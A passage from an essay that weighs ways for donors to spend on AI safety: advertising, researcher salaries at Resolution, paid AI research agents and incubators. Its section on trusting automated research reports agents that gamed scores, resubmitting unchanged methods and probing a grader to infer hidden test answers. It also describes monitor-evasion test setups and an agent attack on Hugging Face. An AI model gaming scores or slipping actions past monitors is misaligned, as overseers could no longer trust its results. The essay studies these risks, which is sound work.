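The AI Doc can't explain much of this change, since its cinema audience was tiny and it reached Netflix only seven weeks before the election. Data centres are a better explanation. They were barely a political issue in 2025, but in November the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. People could see the buildings and worry about their own electricity bills. Texas governor Greg Abbott had promoted his state as a centre of AI development. Before losing his seat, he announced a halt to new permits, a faster reversal than most safety campaigns have achieved.

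AI companies also supplied publicity at no cost to safety donors. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, said that executives' public warnings about job losses and other dangers had reinforced voters' anxiety. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have added to that anxiety, but none of these polls separates the effect of incidents from that of data centres or advertising. Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is weak evidence about the effect of the advertisements, because those candidates may have been in harder races or faced opponents who took the same position.

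People often oppose data centres for reasons other than AI safety. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life, 10% utility bills and 13% a broad distrust of AI or the industry. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby.

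The Counterfactual proposes building on such overlaps by funding a coalition of parents, workers, environmentalists, privacy advocates and others with grievances against AI companies. This could produce far more political pressure than a campaign about superintelligence alone. But each group wants something different, and a ban on local data centres may move construction elsewhere without making any model safer. To serve AI safety, the coalition would also need to support measures such as independent testing before release or mandatory incident reports. Campaigners could prepare those proposals in advance and buy advertising once an incident has drawn public attention, instead of paying to create that attention.

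### A ceiling of $500 million a year

One rough guess in the field is that awareness campaigns could use about $500 million a year. This is based on anti-smoking campaigns, which spend about $80 million a year, and Coca-Cola, which spends about $4 billion on advertising. The guess is close to the geometric mean of the two, $566 million, which makes it a reasonable placeholder, but it gives donors almost no information about the value of an additional dollar.

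Advertising is one way to spend very large sums. At three cents a view, $500 million a year would buy about 17 billion views of short YouTube advertisements, or roughly one a week for every American. An advertising budget the size of Coca-Cola's, $4 billion, would buy more than one a day. Existing video channels could use far less. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, has spent $4.4 million over its lifetime, more than all the other channels in the YouTube study combined. Spending $500 million a year on independent creators would be more than 50 times what the whole group has spent over its lifetime. Big films could use the money faster, since The Counterfactual puts the cost of making and marketing a film like *Barbie* at $200–300 million, but a couple of failures would use up a year's budget.

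Large campaigns can also do harm. Between 1998 and 2004, Congress provided nearly $1 billion for television and other advertising to discourage teenagers from using drugs. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik et al., 2008), which interviewed a national sample of young people several times, found no reduction in marijuana use and some signs that teenagers who saw more of the advertisements later became more likely to start. One possible reason is that constant warnings made drug use seem common. Most of the young people remembered the advertisements, so the campaign would have looked successful if it had been judged only by how many people it reached.

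A $500 million campaign would also attract suspicion, as Public First does over its Anthropic money, and the criticism would be hard to answer if the advertisements supported rules that Anthropic also wants. Naming the donors and using messengers with no stake in AI companies would reduce this suspicion. Repeated predictions of disaster could also make people tired of the subject or convince them that nothing can help, and only testing can show how serious that danger is.

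A reader commenting on The Counterfactual's proposal suggested asking a funder for $1 million to run trials and focus groups, then returning in six months with a plan for spending $100 million. A trial across media markets would cost more, perhaps $20 million, but that is only 4% of one year's spending at the supposed ceiling. If the trial showed that the extra advertising didn't change what people cared about or did, the donors could save the other 96%.

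## Higher pay for safety researchers: the Resolution grant

Donors can buy advertising in bulk, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and AI companies also want to hire them. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to the new nonprofit Resolution, is partly an attempt to compete for these researchers.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. His co-founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that raised about $600,000 in 2023, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*. Resolution hopes to find stronger reasons than test results to trust AI systems that are more capable than people. It describes its research as a set of theoretical and experimental bets, all of which could fail.

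Pirate Wires (2026) dates the organisation's start to June and the grant announcement to early July. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution says $108 million of it is a base amount, which includes a small regranting budget, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Making that part conditional protects Coefficient if Resolution can't find enough good people, but it gives Resolution a reason to lower its hiring standard when it is close to its hiring target.

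Resolution sought $100–150 million at its launch and received more than that. It is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if its early work succeeds. It could then spend more over several years than the whole field now spends in one year.

### What a year of work costs

Neither Resolution nor Coefficient has announced how long the grant will last. Redwood's large grant covers two years and Epoch's covers three, so two or three years is a reasonable guess. Resolution had nearly 30 staff in early August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and aims for 40–80 within two years of its launch.

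The table assumes that staff numbers rise steadily from 30 to the target over two years and then stay there. It also assumes that Resolution spends the whole grant and no other money, and that it receives the conditional money only if it reaches 80 staff.

| Term | Staff at the end | Staff-years | Money spent | Cost per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 40 | 70 | $108 million | $1.5 million |
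| Two years | 80 | 110 | $160 million | $1.5 million |
| Three years | 40 | 110 | $108 million | $1.0 million |
| Three years | 80 | 190 | $160 million | $0.8 million |

Faster hiring would lower the cost. Resolution's *Operations Staff* listing mentions more than 60 staff within six months, though an AI system wrote that description.

Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes make up an estimated 30% to 55% of the totals in the table. Resolution's *Research Engineer* lists five pay levels for in-person work, from $236,000 to $930,000 a year. Scientists have the same scale, and *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* says strong candidates typically join at $236,000 or $346,000. Operations staff earn $198,000. The estimate assumes that the average salary is $350,000 and that benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter, for a total of about $440,000 per person. The rest of the money pays for computing,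 including AI systems that help with the research, as well as security, offices and regranting.

Other employers' salaries overlap with these. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, offers $250,000–450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* post. The Alignment Research Center, a smaller theory group, offers most people $150,000–400,000 in *Researcher (expression of interest)*. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), a post at an AI safety centre, has a lower base salary of $124,200–156,000. If Resolution paid $140,000 on average, it would save about $260,000 per staff-year, less than a fifth of the two-year estimate, but it would probably lose many of its staff.

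Frontier developers' advantage is equity. The salary range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is $350,000–500,000, which Resolution can match. But someone who received $500,000 of Anthropic shares at the March 2025 price had shares worth $7.4 million at the offering price. Resolution says it won't try to match that. Its offers may become more attractive in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can sell their shares and will need another large income less.

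### When higher pay attracts few extra people

If donors raise pay across the whole field, much of the money goes to people who already work there. How much depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. Let w be pay, L the number of researchers, ε the elasticity and A a constant that sets the scale. Then

L = A w<sup>ε</sup>

and the total payroll, P, is

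P = wL = A w<sup>1+ε</sup>

When the payroll doubles, pay rises by a factor of 2<sup>1/(1+ε)</sup> and the number of researchers by a factor of 2<sup>ε/(1+ε)</sup>. With an elasticity ε of 0.5, pay rises by about 59% and the number of researchers by only about 26%.

Suppose 1,000 researchers earn $300,000 each, for a payroll of $300 million. Another $300 million a year brings in 260 more researchers and raises everyone's pay to about $476,000. The original 1,000 receive $176 million of the new money. Each additional researcher costs donors about $1.15 million, more than twice that researcher's salary.

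Nobody has measured the elasticity of supply for AI safety, so the 0.5 used here is illustrative. An elasticity of 2 would instead give 59% more people and 26% more pay. Supply probably becomes more elastic over several years, as students choose the subject and people from neighbouring fields retrain. A single employer can also expand more easily than the whole field, because it can hire from other employers in the field.

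Austan Goolsbee looked for this effect in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He compared the pay of American scientists and engineers in a long-running household survey with changes in federal research spending. When spending rose, so did pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depends heavily on the defence budget. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high because they ignore the rise in wages. If so, an estimate of 100 extra units of research should be about 67–77.

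National budgets and wages can rise together for other reasons, so Goolsbee's estimate is less reliable than an experimental one would be. He also studied workforces far larger than AI safety's. Philanthropists spend too little to raise the pay of all machine-learning researchers, but they could easily start a bidding war for the few who can lead an alignment team. Still, a pay rise helps if it stops someone from leaving for a company, and some researchers will donate part of it.

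### Meta's offers and the $7 billion proposal

Meta made much larger offers in 2025, when it set up a laboratory to build superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the money was not all a signing bonus.

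The Wall Street Journal reported that by August Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, but only two from Anthropic. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within a month. OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 employees, so Meta's campaign also raised pay for people who didn't change jobs.

A company can therefore assemble a team in a few months by offering very high pay. But nobody outside Meta knows how many people refused its offers, so we can't use its campaign to estimate how strongly recruitment responds to pay. Anthropic lost few people, perhaps because its staff were loyal to its mission, but they also had shares that were about to rise sharply.

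One rough proposal is for donors to make similar offers to people who would work on AI safety. In its most optimistic version, they would hire 50 exceptional people at $100 million a year each and 200 less senior people at $10 million each, for a total of $7 billion a year. The proposal stops at 250 people because of the shortage of managers.

The average hire would cost $28 million, as much as about 19 staff-years at Resolution if its grant lasts two years. Each of the top 50 would cost as much as 67 staff-years. AI researchers may differ that much in ability, since one good idea can change how every large model is trained, but donors would have to recognise the right people in advance. The best researchers may also be the hardest to recruit, since many are already rich.

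US nonprofits generally owe a 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million a year. On these salaries, the tax would be about $1.4 billion, raising the total to $8.4 billion. Resolution's highest salary, $930,000, is just below the threshold. A charity must also be able to show that its leaders' pay is reasonable for the work.

The proposal is therefore more useful for estimating how much money could be spent on pay than for deciding what a donor should do. A more sensible trial would offer perhaps ten people $2–5 million each a year for two years, and have outside experts judge their work at the end. That would cost $20–50 million a year before tax.

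### Changing subject and changing motive

Someone who trains frontier models already has many of the skills that safety research needs, but choosing good problems also takes knowledge of the subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how much it costs to persuade scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes invites proposals on a topic it has chosen. Myers measured how similar each invitation was to scientists' earlier work, then examined how that similarity and the money on offer affected who applied.

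Myers found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly took substantial extra funding. But the scientists who won these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. He studied grants in medical research, where a new subject can require new equipment and years of preparation, so moving from AI capabilities to AI safety may be cheaper. Moving from philosophy to AI alignment, as Resolution's philosophy programme invites people to do, could take longer.

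Money alone may not make anyone care about safety research. Someone who finds it dull could spend two well-paid years on whatever work is most like their old job, and perhaps make AI systems more capable by doing so. High salaries also attract applicants who feign concern about catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that higher pay doesn't drive out motivation. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied recruitment for a Mexican government programme that offered 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted applicants who were more able and at least as interested in public service. But those jobs paid hundreds of dollars a month, and an offer of $10 million may attract a different kind of person. Employers can reduce this risk with paid trial projects. The Alignment Research Center does something similar by inviting people for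 one to three months before deciding whether to hire them.

### Researchers gained and researchers moved

Most of Resolution's known early staff already worked on AI safety. Resolution hired several people from the AI Security Institute and merged with Timaeus. Another established group, which studies the mathematical foundations of goals and reasoning, announced that it was joining in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Counting all these people as new safety researchers would greatly exaggerate the grant's counterfactual impact.

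Suppose 25 of the first 30 staff would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, and that better colleagues and more computing power make them 20% more productive. That adds the equivalent of five researchers, and the other five staff, who are new to the field, bring the gain to ten. At $1.5 million per staff-year, all 30 staff cost $45 million a year, or $4.5 million for each researcher gained. If moving makes the 25 people 50% more productive instead, the gain is 17.5 researchers and the cost of each falls to about $2.6 million.

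Resolution argues that such improvements could be large. Small groups may exchange ideas only every six months, which leaves few chances to learn from each other if superintelligence is a few years away. Researchers in the same building can notice sooner that one group's method solves another's problem. This is plausible, but Resolution is too young to have shown it. Merging groups can also narrow the range of ideas, and Resolution will give its research directors substantial control over their own hiring and research to limit that risk.

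Employers that lose people to Resolution may also replace them. If the AI Security Institute fills a vacancy with a university mathematician, the field gains a researcher at the institute rather than at Resolution. If it can't fill the vacancy, the British government loses expertise that a nonprofit can't easily provide from outside.

Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could help found other organisations. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so others will have to train them. Coefficient could measure the net gain by asking each recruit what job they would otherwise have taken, then checking a year later whether their old employer had filled the post.

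### Whether a safety hire slows AI development

When a safety organisation hires someone who was making AI systems more capable, it may both speed up safety work and slow down capabilities work. The slowdown depends on how good the replacement is. If the replacement can do 90% as much, the former employer loses only 10% of the original employee's contribution, plus whatever it loses while the job is empty.

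For most employees, this loss is probably small. OpenAI lost over 20 people to Meta in 2025 with no obvious interruption to its releases. New companies are also raising money to hire the same people. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years, an average of $11.5 billion a year, which is well above even the $7 billion proposal.

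A few people may be much harder to replace, such as those who know how to keep a giant training run from failing. Hiring several at once could delay their company, but the company would probably respond as OpenAI did, with larger bonuses. The chance of a $100 million safety salary could even attract more people to capability work, because they would need that experience to qualify. Donors should therefore judge these hires mainly by the safety work they do and treat any delay to AI development as an extra benefit.

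### Pay at other nonprofits

A researcher on $140,000 may resent a former colleague who earns $451,000 for similar work. Pay can also differ within Resolution, where engineers at the lowest level earn $236,000 in person but $141,000 remotely. Resentment matters because small organisations rely on one another for advice and referees, and a director may spend the year trying to keep staff instead of managing research.

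Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason for refusing to match Meta's individual offers. He thought it unfair for one employee to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Meta had happened to choose that employee. Anthropic's valuable shares made this policy easier to keep than it would be for a small charity.

The alternative is to raise pay at many nonprofits at once. Giving each of the estimated 1,400 people who work in AI safety a $100,000 raise would cost $140 million a year, about 14% of what safety nonprofits now spend. The cost to donors would be lower, because companies and governments already pay some of those people. Organisations may still fall behind on pay if their donors are less willing than Coefficient Giving to fund higher salaries.

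Low salaries also favour people with savings or well-paid partners, and push others towards AI companies once they have children or debts. A donor can reasonably pay enough that money is no longer the main reason to leave, without trying to match the gains from a successful stock-market listing.

### Safety staff who stay at AI companies

Some researchers can do more good inside a frontier developer. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* says the team puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI releases. An outsider with an equally good technique has to persuade the company to use it. Staff can also see problems during training and argue for delaying a model before the public knows it exists. If the most worried people leave, those who remain may object less often.

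Irving and his co-founders considered joining an AI company, which they accept would have given them better access to models and better security. But they think safety teams at these companies have settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if their research finds only obstacles. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi writes that companies discourage current employees from speaking publicly about extreme risks, mainly through cultural pressure.

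Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September is the clearest recent case of someone gaining influence by leaving. Data analyst David Shor, quoted by thezvi, says the importance of AI to voters rose as much in a week around then as in the previous year. The Hugging Face attack had already made people pay attention, so the rise can't all be credited to Coxon. He also didn't need a large salary from a donor to resign.

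A donor trying to hire a company's safety researcher should ask whether the company will refill the post. If it will hire someone equally able, its safety work loses little. But if it will close the post, the new job must be worth more than the influence the researcher gives up. This is most likely for someone who could found a new organisation or whose best ideas the company won't support, and least likely for someone whose methods the company already puts straight into its next model.

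## Buying AI labour for safety research

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from AI models doing research, which will take "lots of tokens". Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and developers charge for them by the million. If models can do the work, a donor can run thousands of copies at once without persuading people to change jobs or pushing up salaries.

### Why demand could be almost unlimited

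An argument that circulated in the field in spring 2026 assumes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. Human safety researchers couldn't keep up, but anyone with money could pay to use the same models for safety research. Philanthropists might therefore be able to spend almost any sum and still do a lot of good with the last dollar.

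Even people who take the argument seriously call it very uncertain. AI labour could be important and still not give donors a good way to spend $10 billion or more in today's money. The spending would also be concentrated in a short period, and nobody knows when that will be. For now, one rough guess is that safety researchers could spend about $100 million a year on computing for their experiments. Researchers inside AI companies benefit a lot from abundant computing, while those outside mostly don't feel short of it, perhaps because they have never planned experiments that need it.

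### Faults that a benchmark can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten common faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

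Each fault had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any one score fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one narrow version of the fault. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero.

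The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The safeguard rejected only drops too large to be chance, and with 200 test prompts a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to qualify.

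Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

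Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted one idea and never saw a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and is partly due to luck. A person who could run 150 experiments would do better too. The more informative result for donors is that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. Agents don't seem to need people to suggest methods for problems like these.

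AI agents can score well on a research task without producing ideas that work in a production system. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on nine agents that tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers who spent a week tuning existing methods closed 23%. But when the team tested one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been due to chance.

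Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only ten faults.

### Research questions without a score

Much of safety research has no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000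 of model time for each question, plus GPUs. The researchers who had written the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

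The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents could consult a reviewing program, which rejected every draft and identified many of the faults the authors later found, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget, so a bigger one would probably not have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

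Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The team discloses that some members were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The study measured mid-2026 models, and donors could cheaply fund a much larger version with newer ones.

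### What a finished project costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at about $4 per agent-hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000, including computing, on 800 agent-hours, or about $22 per hour. At $22 an hour, $1 billion would buy about 45 million agent-hours, as many hours as 25,000 people work in a year. Neither hourly cost includes the time people spend checking the results.

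A fuller estimate divides the cost of one attempt by the share of attempts, q, that survive checking:

cost per finished project = (tokens × price + GPUs + checking hours × hourly pay) / q

The table applies this to the kind of project Kirgis and colleagues set. The token prices and quantities are illustrative, but the total of $1,200 is close to what each Opus agent spent. Expert review took days, so the table includes three days of it at $150 an hour. The success rate is a guess.

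| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 140 million tokens at $5 per million | $700 |
| Text the model writes | 20 million tokens at $25 per million | $500 |
| GPU rental | Small experiments | $300 |
| Human checking | 24 hours at $150 | $3,600 |
| One attempt | | $5,100 |
| One finished project | One attempt in ten succeeds | $51,000 |

A sound research paper would be cheap at $51,000, since one staff-year at Resolution may cost $1.5 million. Checking makes up about 70% of the paper's cost. Halving model prices would reduce that cost by only 12%, to $45,000. Cutting checking time from 24 hours to two would reduce it to $18,000.

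### What runs short first

Funders of open-ended research by AI would run out of people who can check the results long before they ran out of money. Spending $1 billion a year on such projects would pay for about 196,000 attempts, but checking them would take 2,600 experts working full-time, almost twice as many people as now work in AI safety. If 200 experienced researchers spent half their time checking, they could cover 7,500 attempts a year. That would cost $38 million, of which only $11 million would go on models and GPUs.

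Scored problems need much less checking, but a donor would soon run out of good ones. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $1,000 at $4 an hour each, before GPU rental, so spending $100 million would take 100,000 such runs. Each new problem also needs several reliable benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues found that gains on a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Some dangerous faults have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each attempt slower and more expensive.

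Resolution hopes to make checking easier by combining theory with experiments, since a false result would have to pass both kinds of test. It claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But a correct proof may still rest on the wrong definition, and Resolution suspects that choosing definitions is the hardest part of mathematics. Its automation will therefore begin much like ordinary AI-assisted programming, with people choosing the questions and working back and forth with the models. Models from one family will check the work of models from another.

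*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a personal proposal from a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a donor could use staged grants to find out which approaches scale. A team would first receive about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing, to show that spending more on its system produces more safety. If it succeeded, it would receive $14 million and then $108 million, of which $100 million would pay for running the system. The funder and the team would agree beforehand on the evidence needed to release more money.

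The proposal's most promising use is monitoring. Some models try to get harmful actions past a monitor, others improve the monitor, and the score is the share of attacks it catches. Ten million test cases at $10 each would cost $100 million. The team might learn to raise the score without making anything safer, in which case, under the proposal, the funder should stop. But a team that stands to gain $100 million is a poor judge of whether this has happened, so someone else should run the tests, using attacks the team has never seen.

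If ten teams started, four received the second grant and two received the third, the programme would cost $322 million over several years, which is a substantial sum but far less than $10 billion.

### Paying the companies that build the models

A donor who sells Anthropic shares to buy time on Claude gives part of the money back to Anthropic. But if half the price were profit, a $100 million purchase would earn only $50 million for a company that listed at $1.5 trillion. A bigger worry is that a group whose research depends on one developer's models may hesitate to criticise that developer. Buying from several companies and using open models where they are good enough reduce this risk. It also helps when a donor pays full price, because the group then doesn't need gifts from developers. OpenAI, for example, donated the credits that Kirgis and colleagues used to test GPT-5.6 Sol.

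The best models may not be for sale. Developers normally have a strong commercial reason to sell access, but the limits on Fable 5 show that they may withhold the abilities safety researchers want. Resolution expects some developers to share their best models only with groups that have excellent security, and others to need someone else's permission to share theirs. Donors can pay for that security now. They can also reserve computing capacity, but this would be of limited use during an intelligence explosion if the newest models stayed inside the companies.

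Falling prices are a good reason to hold back most of the money. If the price of a given piece of AI work halves every year, a dollar kept for a year buys twice as much of it. Benchmarks and experienced checkers won't get cheaper in the same way, and they take time to develop. A sensible donor would pay for those first, along with enough AI labour to learn which tasks the models can do.

### Trusting the results

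The most serious objection is that models may be least reliable at the work safety research most needs from them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This could happen even if no model tries to deceive anyone, because alignment includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution is one of the paper's four authors.

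Suppose the case for releasing a model rests on 20 findings, each with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one finding is wrong is 18%. If the flaws all come from a mistaken assumption shared by the AI models that did the research, asking those models to check again won't reveal it.

Agents also cheat when a score is available. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. None of the researchers had predicted their agents' tricks. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% rate may be a poor guide to cheating by a model that is.

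*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated experiments can first improve the methods people use to evaluate AI work, including ways to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. This is a good early use of money because it makes part of the verification problem measurable. Researchers can plant known errors in a set of papers and count how many each checking method finds. But they can only plant errors they have thought of, so a method that finds them all could still miss other kinds.

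## Incubators for new safety organisations

Higher salaries and AI labour help only if somebody runs an organisation that can use them well. An incubator tries to produce more such organisations. It chooses promising founders, pays them for a few months, advises them and introduces them to people who might fund the next stage. Some incubators also help founders find a co-founder. Accelerators offer similar help to teams that have already started.

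The usual format comes from Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. It picks a batch of companies from one pool of applications and offers them all the same $500,000 deal, so it doesn't have to negotiate each investment separately.

### How scarce founders are

If the logarithmic model also holds for single organisations, a dollar does ten times as much good at a group spending $2 million a year as at an equally good group spending $20 million. A donor who has already funded the established groups generously may therefore do better by helping someone start a new one. But k, the model's scale constant, depends on the founders. If the new group's k is only a tenth as large, the advantage disappears.

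Several organisations say that the field lacks founders. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), an advertisement from a research group on AI governance, makes the same point about organisations. Chen argues that when money is plentiful, the scarce things are organisations, people and good ideas, so he urges keen newcomers to start projects instead of new ways of distributing funds.

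All three are recruiting founders, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. People who would like to start something seem fairly easy to find. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people looking for co-founders, announced in late November. It had two genuine sign-ups in the first two days, but within a week it had 30 participants and had turned others away. The shortage is probably of people whom a funder would trust with several million dollars.

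This shortage overlaps with the shortage of grantmakers, who also have to find founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient has advertised for recruiters to help its grantmakers. An incubator can also take over some of the search for founders.

### Four current programmes

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders, especially among staff at frontier developers. According to Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, the programme has a network of talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days with other organisations. It has no fixed group or course, so it is closer to a recruitment drive with grants attached than to an incubator. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three grant sizes, and a founder whose idea is going well after three months can apply for the next size before the first grant ends.

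Catalyze Impact ran its first incubator from November 2024 to February 2025, partly online and partly in London. Seldon Labs runs a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for companies working on AI security and assurance (checking that AI systems are safe to use). Surplus, a joint project of Manifund and the San Francisco workspace Mox, backs software start-ups. Its first group ran from 27 July to 16 October 2026.

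| Programme | Programme money | Intake | Money per team | Length | Legal form of the ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | Part of Coefficient's grantmaking | Open call | $200,000–2 million, then $2–20 million, then $20–200 million or more | 9–18 months for the smallest grants | Mostly nonprofits |
| Catalyze | $635,000 in its original plan | 11 organisations | Stipends on request, and possible later gifts of $50,000–300,000 | About three months | Nonprofits and companies |
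| Seldon | Private investors, plus $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 5–10 teams in its second group | An investment at the start | About four months | Companies |
| Surplus | $1.5 million for its first group | About 10 founders | $100,000 | 12 weeks | Companies |

According to *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, Catalyze Impact wanted up to 20 participants for its programme. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, enough for a reduced version of the programme. Of the eleven organisations Catalyze lists as having taken part, at least seven were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits, and at least three were companies. Their work ranged from protecting whistleblowers at AI companies to making tamper-proof boxes for AI chips. One company's work is only loosely related to AI safety: it records the brain activity of mice in the hope of eventually emulating whole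 brains.

Eight of the eleven organisations were seeking a combined $4–5 million. Some months later, the three organisations that Catalyze highlighted had together raised about $315,000 from Catalyze's circle of donors. One of the three, Coordinal Research, automates safety research and was created jointly by the founders of two of the original eleven. These sums were far short of Catalyze's original target, which was for at least 30% of its organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year.

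Seldon Labs reports that the companies in its first group raised over $10 million between them and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that investors and developers wanted what the companies sold. It doesn't show how much the companies reduced the risk of a catastrophe, or how much of their success they owed to Seldon.

Surplus invests $100,000 in each company, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. Surplus says the money later converts into shares at a company value of no more than $2 million, so it buys at least 5% before new investors dilute it. Ten such investments come to $1 million, which leaves $500,000 for running the programme. The group finished less than two months ago, too recently for anyone to judge its companies.

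GovAI offers a slower route for one founder at a time, with a year's salary and $150,000 of seed funding from partner donors. The year of salary may suit people who can't give up a job for a three-month programme with no promise of money afterwards.

### Evidence from charities and start-ups elsewhere

The closest precedent is Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator run by Ambitious Impact (AIM), which started in 2018 and works mostly on global health and animal welfare. AIM's researchers look for promising ideas, then recruit and pair up founders to carry them out. A founder can therefore join without an idea, and the incubator can fill a gap that no applicant has noticed.

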